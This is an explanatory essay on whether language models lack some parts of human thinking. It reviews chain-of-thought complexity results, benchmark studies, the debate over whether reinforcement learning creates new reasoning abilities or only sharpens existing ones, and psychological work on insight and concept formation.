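In *speck1447's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, speck1447 asks why leading models have such an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. One possibility is that the problems they solve yield to large amounts of computation, as chess did. The other is that thinking has separate parts, which may have little to do with one another, and models have only some of them. A commenter replies that a language model with a chain of thought is a general-purpose computer, so it could run any cognitive algorithm if it had the right weights. On this view, to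 claim that a model can't do something is to claim that the learning methods won't train it to. The commenter adds that evolution found all the parts of human thinking without any understanding, and that learning methods work better at larger scale.

speck1447 agrees that this is the relevant consideration but still expects models to lack some parts that people use. Training may stop favouring circuits above a certain size, however many layers the network has, though speck1447 isn't confident of this. Such a ceiling would matter little for an operation that splits into small written steps, since each step needs only a small circuit. After briefly using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, speck1447 decided that the separate-parts view is simply true, but offered no test to distinguish a part that models can't have from one that training has not yet produced.

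### Written memory in place of depth

A Google team showed in 2022 that prompting models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems they previously couldn't (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Theorists then used computational complexity to work out why.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, a task called parity, and one pass is only deep enough to combine two values. Eight bits would take three rounds of pairing, so the network can't answer at once. If it writes down the running result after every bit, each pass only has to combine the last result with the next bit:

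| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last result | (even) | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even |
| New result | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even | even | even |

The network still has the same number of layers, but its final answer now depends on eight passes in sequence. With 800 passes, it could handle 800 bits.

The same idea turns a transformer into a general-purpose computer. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, has a fixed set of rules and a head that moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. A transformer can't overwrite its text, but it can write down every move and every new symbol. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it then reads the tape from this record. It adds up the head's past moves to find the current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads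 the symbol written then.

What a fixed-depth transformer can solve depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length *n*:

| Written steps | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| About log *n* | None outside TC0, the class that constant-depth circuits can handle |
| Proportional to *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve in time proportional to *n*² |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
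| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

These results assume that numerical precision grows with the input, and some also assume idealised attention. A real model has fixed precision and a maximum text length.

The short chains in the first row add little because so few different ones are possible. For an input of 1,024 symbols, log₂ *n* is 10, and ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one in which every token is what the model would have written, and take the answer from that chain.

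For tracking state and finding connections in a network, extra layers are more efficient than extra tokens. The number of layers only has to grow as log *n*, but Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, if the usual conjectures about circuits are right, the number of tokens has to grow faster.

For some tasks, the number of steps has to grow much faster. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an idealised transformer in which every attention head attends to exactly one position. They proved that computing parity, multiplying, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points all take a number of steps at least proportional to the size of the input.

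The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them, which keeps a short chain from depending on all the other bits. A short chain can still check whether every bit is 1, because a single 0 makes the answer no and one head can find it. Parity depends on every bit, so a short chain must sometimes get it wrong.

Ordinary attention can average over many positions, so this bound doesn't apply directly to real models. Some theoretical transformers compute parity without any chain. But trained networks behaved much as the bound suggests. On inputs of up to 500 bits, they succeeded only if they wrote down at least about every third running result. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such lower bounds are known, so for most operations nobody knows how long the chain has to be.

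### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can use extra computation on one long chain of reasoning or on many short ones whose answers a program then combines. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a task where the model is given the links in two separate but identical networks of points and has to say which of two goals is in the same network as the starting point.

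In the simplest case, each network is a single path. If each written step looks up the neighbours of one point, 19 lookups are always enough for paths of length 20. With nine or fewer lookups, the answer is exactly as good as a coin flip, so taking a vote across many such chains of steps doesn't help.

A harder version has a series of junctions, with two routes from each to the next, one twice as long as the other. A chain that picks routes at random travels, on average, one and a half times the short route's length per junction. If its length limit is well below that average, it can finish only by happening to pick the short route at most junctions. Its advantage over guessing then shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, and the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially. A single chain almost always succeeds if its limit is somewhat more than twice the short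 route's length per junction.

These proofs simplify what a transformer can do, since a pass may follow more than one link, but the experiments showed the same pattern. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a small transformer, keeping the best of its attempts, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, taking a majority vote. Within a certain range of length limits, both models needed many more attempts to make up for a slightly lower limit. The researchers chose the task because it seems to require steps in sequence. Where the parts of a problem don't depend on each other, short chains may do as well with less computation, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

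### When writing helps and when it hurts

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three models from 2024 on five common benchmarks. The models either had to answer almost immediately, with a limit of 32 tokens on most benchmarks, or could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
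|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Writing out the steps improved accuracy greatly in mathematics but only a little on questions that mostly test knowledge. It also helped more on problems with more steps. On MATH, the larger Qwen model's accuracy without written steps fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With written steps, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the arithmetic problems, the gains from writing remained between 60 and 65 points,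 so memorised answers can't explain them.

Kurtulush attributes the gains to the limited depth of a single pass. That is doubtful for school arithmetic, because the problems take two to eight steps and the larger Qwen model has 64 layers. The models may instead never have learned to chain calculations internally. They also used far more computation in total when they wrote out the steps, as Kurtulush acknowledges.

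Writing out the steps clearly hurt only the smallest model's programming score, which fell by 28.7 points. Kurtulush has no explanation for this. In the condition without reasoning, models could use 256 tokens to write the program, so the comparison is between writing code directly and explaining it first. None of these models was trained to reason at length before answering, so the gains and this loss may differ in size for current models.

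Reasoning models also depend on what they write. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, let four open models finish their reasoning, then replaced it with meaningless filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Given only the first half of its reasoning on a set of competition problems, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. Shuffling the sentences had little effect, since the model could still find the one that stated the answer.

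### Whether each step fits in a pass

The model produces each token in the chain with one forward pass, so the general-purpose-computer argument covers an operation only if the operation can be broken into steps that each fit in a single pass.

He and colleagues tested this with small networks that tracked rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain, networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements. With a chain that recorded every result, networks solved all lists of up to 128 rearrangements. But networks that learned to record only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing among the 60 possible orders.

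Four-layer networks without a chain followed about 30 rearrangements when training supplied the correct order after each one, so there must be enough layers to follow two in one pass. The networks that skipped results more likely failed because their training never included the order between the two rearrangements.

The same is probably true of the larger models that He and colleagues tested on the same problem, described in words as rotations of an object. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B, from 2025, found the final position after four rotations 62% of the time. Without a chain, none of the Qwen3 models got above 3%, even on two easier sets of rotations that constant-depth circuits can handle. Four rotations are too few for depth to be the problem. Newer models probably don't have the weakness in written tracking, since Lee's followed 1,000 room swaps without an error.

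A step may also become harder as the chain gets longer, because the model has to find the right earlier token among more text. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) examined which chains a transformer can learn from short examples and still continue correctly when they are much longer. Under an idealised account of training, they proved that if the vocabulary is fixed, success at all lengths is guaranteed only for problems in TC0. By this standard, writing out the steps no longer gives the model extra power. Weights that solve harder problems exist, but training on short chains is not guaranteed to find them.

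The main obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by giving each memory location its own label and having the model write down changes instead of values. Suppose the record for *x* reads "3 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 5". There are two changes to 5 and one away from it, so *x* must now be 5. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the last entry.

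With these two devices, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, but the number of available labels has to grow with the size of the problem. Small networks handled longer inputs better with the new format, and so did three language models from 2024 and early 2025 when the prompt used it.

Even when each step is small enough for a model to do, there may be too many to write out. A network with 10 billion weights does about 10 billion multiplications for each token. A smaller model could in principle imitate one pass of this network by writing out every multiplication, if it knew the network's weights. At one token per multiplication and 100 tokens a second, this would take more than three years.

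Mistakes also accumulate over long chains. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will finish a 1,000-step chain without an error only about 37% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. A model may therefore be unable to perform an operation in practice because it would take too long or go wrong too often, and better training may not be enough to fix either problem.

### Whether tokens can hold the intermediate results

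The argument also requires the model to write each intermediate result as tokens. About 720 tokens could hold everything in a state of 768 16-bit numbers, so the amount of information is not necessarily an obstacle. But the model would have to learn a notation for such states that appears nowhere in human text. In practice, models write words, which may preserve only a small part of a state. This could be why progress slowed when Chen and colleagues turned a state into a single token in their latent-reasoning experiment.

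*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no number of separate if-then rules can capture how steering, speed and balance continuously affect one another in a skill such as cycling. The sociologist Harry Collins instead argues that physics can fully explain cycling, but people can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation.

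Collins's view seems closer to the truth for computers, which routinely simulate continuous motion in small separate steps. A language model's states are also numbers with limited precision. The remaining problem is time, because a cyclist has to correct a wobble in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for very few written steps.

In humour, music and creative writing, according to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), putting the relevant knowledge into words can destroy it, because part of the aim is for speaker and listener to find that they share an unspoken understanding. However, a comedian can plan a joke in a notebook without reading the notes aloud, and a model can likewise write out its reasoning without including it in its answer.

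The paper's other argument, which draws on work by Collins and Martin Kusch, is harder to answer. In tasks such as writing a genuine love letter, a social group keeps changing what counts as doing them well, so no fixed procedure stays right. Neither a longer chain of steps nor a deeper network would solve that problem.

### Splitting an operation differently

A model can divide an operation differently from the way people do. *TACIT* (2026) describes a network that solves mazes through a continuous series of internal states. Nothing recognisable appears until about 70% of the way through, and the paper reports that no verbal procedure can be extracted from those states. But there are simple written procedures for solving mazes, such as blocking off dead ends until only the route is left. Being unable to put a model's method into words is therefore weak evidence that the task has no written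 solution.

Parity can be split into steps in a way that suits a transformer better than a person. Kraus and colleagues describe a program that ignores the order of the bits. It writes "even, odd, even, odd" and so on, and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes four words and correctly ends on "odd". A person would find it absurd to recount the 1s before writing each word, but attention can compare the two totals in parallel. The program also never has to find the next bit, a step that gets harder as the input gets longer.

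Every operation that a computer can perform in polynomial time can provably be split into written steps in some way. But a model still has to learn the split in training, and He and colleagues' networks failed even when the only missing step was to combine two rearrangements. Nobody knows whether a skill like the mechanic's diagnosis from a clicking noise has a written procedure short enough to use.

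## Whether reinforcement learning creates operations or combines old ones

A written procedure is useful only if training leads a model to write it. For reasoning models, much of that training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct results without showing the model how to reach them. Researchers disagree about whether this can give a model an operation it lacked, or only leads it to use more often, and in new combinations, the operations it already has.

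The question is hard because a reward can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and gives every attempt a score:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for attempts at the same problem, then makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems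 the model always fails are the ones that most need new patterns of reasoning, and argues that some outside structure, such as a curriculum, has to come first.

A long training run can still produce rare events. With 50,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, an operation that appears once in a million attempts has a 55% chance of appearing at least once. But a single success may have little lasting effect, and some successes are luck. A model with no method gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and the reward then makes whatever it wrote more likely.

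### Four habits and a model that lacked them

In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models from 2024 on this game with the same reinforcement learning. Both had about 3 billion parameters and started with similarly low scores, but Qwen2.5 reached about 60% and Llama 3.2 only about 30%.

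The researchers traced the difference to four habits: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Before the training, Qwen's written reasoning showed all four more often than Llama's. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

They then primed the small Llama model by briefly training it, before reinforcement learning began, to imitate examples of these habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The primed model improved as much as Qwen or more, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. With examples of meaningless placeholder text of the same length, it stayed at 30–35%, so training the model to write more was not enough.

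Reinforcement learning then favoured the habits that helped. In the model primed with all four, verification and backtracking became more frequent, while subgoals and backward chaining became less so. General text could also provide the habits. They were infrequent in 200,000 documents from two mathematics collections, so the researchers selected documents that did contain them, rewrote these, 8.3 million tokens in all, and continued Llama's pretraining on the rewritten text. Llama then kept up with Qwen, but it did not after training on the same amount of mathematical text without the habits.

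These results show that the starting repertoire matters, but they don't show that Llama lacked the underlying operations. A small set of examples with wrong answers could hardly have taught it to compare a total with a target from scratch. It seems more likely that Llama could already make the comparison and learned from the examples to make it in the middle of a solution. The habits are also habits of writing, since another language model identified them from the wording. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one.

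### Telling a sharper ability from a new one

To separate the two, researchers let the model try each problem many times before and after training. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose training improves a model on two kinds of problem:

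| | One attempt, before → after | 256 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Already within reach | 1% → 50% | 92% → 100% |
| Practically out of reach | 0.001% → 1% | 0.3% → 92% |

On the first kind, the gap between the old and new models shrinks from 49 points to 8 as the number of attempts grows, because the old model can also find the answer. On the second kind, the gap grows from 1 point to 92.

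In practice, researchers make *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of those:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Pass@*k* can't establish that a model completely lacked an ability. A model that samples its tokens at random gives every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. Pass@*k* shows only which problems the model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

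### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models with up to 32 billion parameters in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models, which lacked this training, caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows the percentage of competition mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved as reinforcement learning progressed.

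| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became four times as reliable on its training problems while the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

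Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is even less plausible because a solution has to pass a set of tests. By contrast, a model distilled from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so the small network could learn methods that reinforcement learning alone had not produced.

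More recent work suggests that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from a small number of token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 contest problems, but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two models had different first choices. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

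With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so borrowing the trained model's decisions kept some of the variety that training had removed. This fits the view that models have the operations but use them at the wrong times. Still, 4% of a typical solution is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterward. Replacing tokens at the same kind of position with the base model's own first choice gave only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices added something beyond making the base model more decisive.

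*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model could already solve every one within 64 attempts. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so accuracy that levels off early can still improve with more training.

### Longer training and composed functions

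Some researchers reply that the early experiments stopped too soon. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes two earlier projects that expanded training. In ProRL, reasoning kept improving over thousands of training steps, and in BroRL, more attempts per problem made the model more likely to find a good solution. Yue and colleagues also found that increasing attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. A higher average score after longer training could mean either that the model has gained an ability or that it has become more reliable.

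Another reply is that base models already do well on ordinary mathematics problems if they get enough attempts, so training on those problems does little to encourage anything new. To avoid this problem, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave 25 text-editing functions meaningless names. If one function removes vowels and another writes a text twice, applying both to "tiger" gives "tgrtgr".

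Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on worked solutions with the definitions removed, so that it learned what each function does. In a second stage of training, they gave it only the functions' names. They then tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in that stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
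| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Rewards on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Rewarding the model on two-function problems also raised its accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to about 15%. On five functions, the gap between the models with and without this training grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, a pattern expected of a new ability. Before the training, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its attempts at three functions. Afterward it never did, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes about a single function.

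The ability carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of that game by imitation solved 17% of three-number puzzles, and rewarding it only on the text functions raised this to 35%. The same rewards did not help a model that had not learned the basics of Countdown.

It is less clear that composition was new to the model. Llama 3.1 was trained on a great deal of computer code, which often nests functions inside functions, and the first stage of the experiment may have trained it to apply only one function at a time. Rewards might then have restored an old ability. The procedure also skipped any problem that the model failed in all 16 attempts, so the model must have solved some two-function problems before it could learn from them.

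A widening gap in pass@*k* can also come from old operations becoming more reliable. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that rewards produce new abilities in this way, by improving small steps the model can already do until it can complete chains of them that were previously out of reach.

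Sometimes reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use a kind of expression it could already write. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed from the training data every Countdown puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. A small Qwen model still learned to use the form. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed one, even with 512 times as many attempts as the training used.

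### Recall and context, learned separately

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked what a model must already be able to do before rewards can teach it to combine operations. They invented biographies of people connected by 39 relations, such as spouse or business partner, and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to recall facts from biographies it had studied and to use new facts supplied with the question. A combined question needs both skills. For example, the supplied text might name a magazine's new chief editor, while the question asks for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model has to remember.

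The researchers first trained models only by imitation of worked answers and tested them on combined questions:

| Training by imitation | Familiar chain of relations | New chain of familiar relations | Chain with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Training the model to imitate answers that combined the two skills worked very well, except when a question contained a relation absent from the training questions. Knowing each skill separately was not enough for the model to combine them reliably.

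Training with rewards on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills separately, on all three kinds of question. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models that had imitated a limited number of answers to combined questions also improved much less, although they started with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. Initial accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how much a model would improve when trained with rewards.

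With up to 512 attempts per question, the model with both skills remained clearly better after reinforcement learning than before. For the model that had imitated combined answers, this improvement disappeared by 32 attempts. On questions that the model with both skills got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, 86% of its first errors initially involved the supplied text, usually early in the chain of reasoning. Afterward, 70% involved recall, usually near the end.

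Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewards create new skills when the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplify old ones. The second claim is well supported for their task, but "create" seems too strong for the first. Before receiving any reward, the model answered about a quarter to a third of the questions that required both skills, so it must sometimes have combined them. Training on as few as 50 such questions, by reward or by imitation, also improved it considerably, so it was probably close to having the ability beforehand.

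### When rewards fail to combine or invent

Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often exceeded 69% on separate mathematical skills but rarely solved problems that required two of them together. The models scored near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to combine skills to a lack of combined problems in the training. Their own model also failed to combine functions when it was rewarded only for using single ones.

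Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a failure that this doesn't explain. They used arithmetic puzzles in which symbols replace the numbers, and rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for solving three to five linked puzzles in a row. The model improved a great deal if it had already imitated solutions to two linked puzzles, but not at all if it had imitated only solutions to single puzzles, although these had taught it every skill it needed.

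They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The length of the rewarded chains may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-part chains, which their model sometimes solved by itself, while the shortest rewarded chain here had three parts. If the model here never solved a three-part chain, it would have had no successes to learn from. Neither group tested this explanation.

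The same study also directly tests whether rewards can produce a missing method. In some puzzles, the model gets a starting value and must find the result of several steps, so working forward is the natural method. In others, it gets the result and must find the starting value, which is easier to do by undoing the steps in reverse. The researchers taught models one or both methods by imitation, then trained them with rewards on puzzles with six to nine steps.

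| Methods taught | Find the result, before → after rewards | Find the starting value, before → after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% |
| Backward only | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% |
| Both | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% |

Before training with rewards, the model that could use both methods picked between them at random. Afterward, it matched the method to the puzzle. Rewards also made backward reasoning much more reliable on long puzzles, if the training puzzles were long too. But the model that could use only the forward method never developed the backward one. This model was small and had repeatedly imitated one style of solution, and the training penalized it for moving far from its starting point, so it had little room to explore. Even so, this is the clearest case of rewards failing to produce a useful operation.

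### Where composition ends and creation begins

There is fairly strong evidence that rewards can teach a model to combine operations it already has, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at a simple combination. Whether this counts as creating an operation depends on how finely we divide reasoning. If we treat backtracking as elementary, a model that learns it from rewards has gained an elementary operation. If we divide backtracking into checking a result, retrieving an earlier state and updating the current one, the model has only learned to combine three operations. In Taatgen's theory, nearly everything people do is a combination of copying and comparing, so rewards could in principle produce most human reasoning without creating an elementary operation.

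Those who think rewards only sharpen a model can point out that every clear success started from something the model already did occasionally. Their opponents can reply that a chain the old model almost never completed in a thousand attempts is new for any practical purpose. The results fit both arguments. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, takes a similar middle position, that rewards sharpen selection where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do.

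Training on progressively harder tasks can extend that limit. A model that practises on two-part problems may start to solve some three-part ones, and can then be rewarded for solving those too. Someone has to find the easier versions, and each stage has to be close enough to the last for a few attempts to succeed.

The 2026 experiments changed the overall evidence only slightly. They add support for the view that short training on familiar mathematics mostly changes which of its existing methods a model uses, and they suggest that composition depends more on earlier training than Yuan and colleagues' results implied. But Zhang, Krishnamurthy and their colleagues used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, smaller than the largest that Yue and colleagues tested in 2025. Leading developers train far larger models for longer, often on tasks where the model acts, receives feedback and tries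 again. Yue and colleagues suggested that this repeated interaction might overcome the base model's limits, but did not test it.

Yuan and colleagues likewise leave open whether rewards could teach the single functions as well as their combinations. To test this directly, researchers could take a model shown to lack one small operation, reward it only for its final answers, and look inside the network to see whether the operation appears.

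## Operations that leave little trace in text

Researchers had to name operations such as combining functions and reasoning backward before they could check whether rewards had taught them to a model. Critics of the claim that models already have every visible operation think that any such list misses most of thinking, because it includes only the operations people notice in themselves or can see in other people's work. They argue that people who watch their own thoughts closely find that the important parts arrive in small leaps, and that they cannot observe what produced them. If so, a model could perform all twelve operations in Li and colleagues' taxonomy and still lack most of what people do when they think.

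Psychologists have good evidence that such leaps exist. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Many then found the solution within a minute, but few of them mentioned the swinging cord when they explained how they got the idea.

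Even a spoken record of that solution would leave out its cause, and published text leaves out more. *Process vs. Product* (Am I Stronger Yet?), written when GPT-4 was the leading model, points out that the training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Conan Doyle devised the plots. Google tried to fill this kind of gap by training a coding tool on programmers' edits instead of finished files, and the tool learned to build up a program in a natural order. The edit log is still incomplete, because five minutes of a programmer's thinking appears in it only as a pause.

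A model trained on text can learn operations that the text leaves out, because gradient descent strengthens any internal process that improves its predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned a way of adding that differs from the schoolbook method it describes. The critics are right that surveys of written reasoning can't rule out a missing operation, but their argument doesn't show that there is one. They also have to say what the operation might be, since nobody can test for it otherwise. Four candidates are specific enough to examine: recasting a problem after getting stuck, forming a new concept, judging a half-formed thought, and learning something lasting from a single episode.

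### Recasting a problem after an impasse

The puzzle of the chessboard with two missing corners becomes easy once the solver thinks about colours. In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave people different versions of the board. One had blank squares, another had the usual colours, and a third had the words "bread" and "butter" on alternating squares. People tended to find the proof fastest with the bread-and-butter board and slowest with the blank one. Words are unexpected on a chessboard, so they draw attention to the alternation that the proof needs. This fits the idea that insight is a search, helped by cues, for something the solver has been ignoring.

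People are bad at telling how that search is going. In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate repeatedly how close they felt to a solution as they worked on problems. The ratings climbed steadily on algebra problems, but on insight problems they stayed low until shortly before people found the answer.

The case that models lack this operation starts with how they seem to choose a description. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay from early 2025, quotes Thane Ruthenis's argument that a model finds the stored type of problem that matches best and fills in the details, whereas a person can build a new picture of the problem and rework it until it fits.

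One of the essay's examples is a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board that must be solved in as few moves as possible. Models made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, although 15 are enough. But when Claude had to explain how to solve such puzzles in general before seeing the board, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. Claude could treat the puzzle as a programming problem, but it didn't switch to that approach when its first one went badly. This is closer to failing to use an operation at the right time than to lacking it, and it is unclear whether current models still need to be asked for a general method first.

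Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can recast problems. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set on the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. Two months earlier, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks (Willison, 2026). He called it an advance in "creative problem solving".

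There may be a simpler explanation for the Erdős result. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were known and only their use in this area seemed new. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. Mathematicians had also struggled to find another object, partly because an influential 1996 paper asserted that it couldn't exist. According to Quanta Magazine, AI helped find it, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A solver who tries as hard to refute a claim as to prove it never reaches the impasse that stopped the others, so doesn't need to escape it.

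People also sometimes solve a problem without reframing it. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes large software projects that became simple after a clever reframing, and others that were finished through long effort without ever becoming simple. An outsider who sees only the finished program might not be able to tell which kind of project it was.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is limited evidence about whether language models can recast a problem, because a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, worked on it with Claude. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post that month, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If the decisive change of viewpoint came early, it could have been Alpöge's.

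### Forming a new concept

People use a concept on problems other than the one it first described. Some concepts take a long time to form. In the psychologist Susan Carey's account of how children learn to count, a child first recites the number words without knowing what they mean. The child then learns "one", "two" and "three" separately, over many months, and only later realises that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. The child can then understand number words in general. In science, forming a concept can take generations. Mathematicians relied on the axiom of choice for years before Ernst Zermelo stated it in 1904.

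*≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an essay from early 2025, regards deriving a concept as the hardest kind of reasoning. It argues that people are poor at following long chains of steps, but can do work that amounts to hundreds of steps because earlier people condensed most of them into concepts. "Dietary fibre", for example, groups many different molecules so that nutritionists can discuss them together. The essay also gives a two-line proof about abelian groups by GPT-4o, which is short only because it uses concepts, such as Pontryagin duality, that took mathematicians a great deal of work to develop. By this argument, models use concepts fluently but take nearly all of them from earlier human work.

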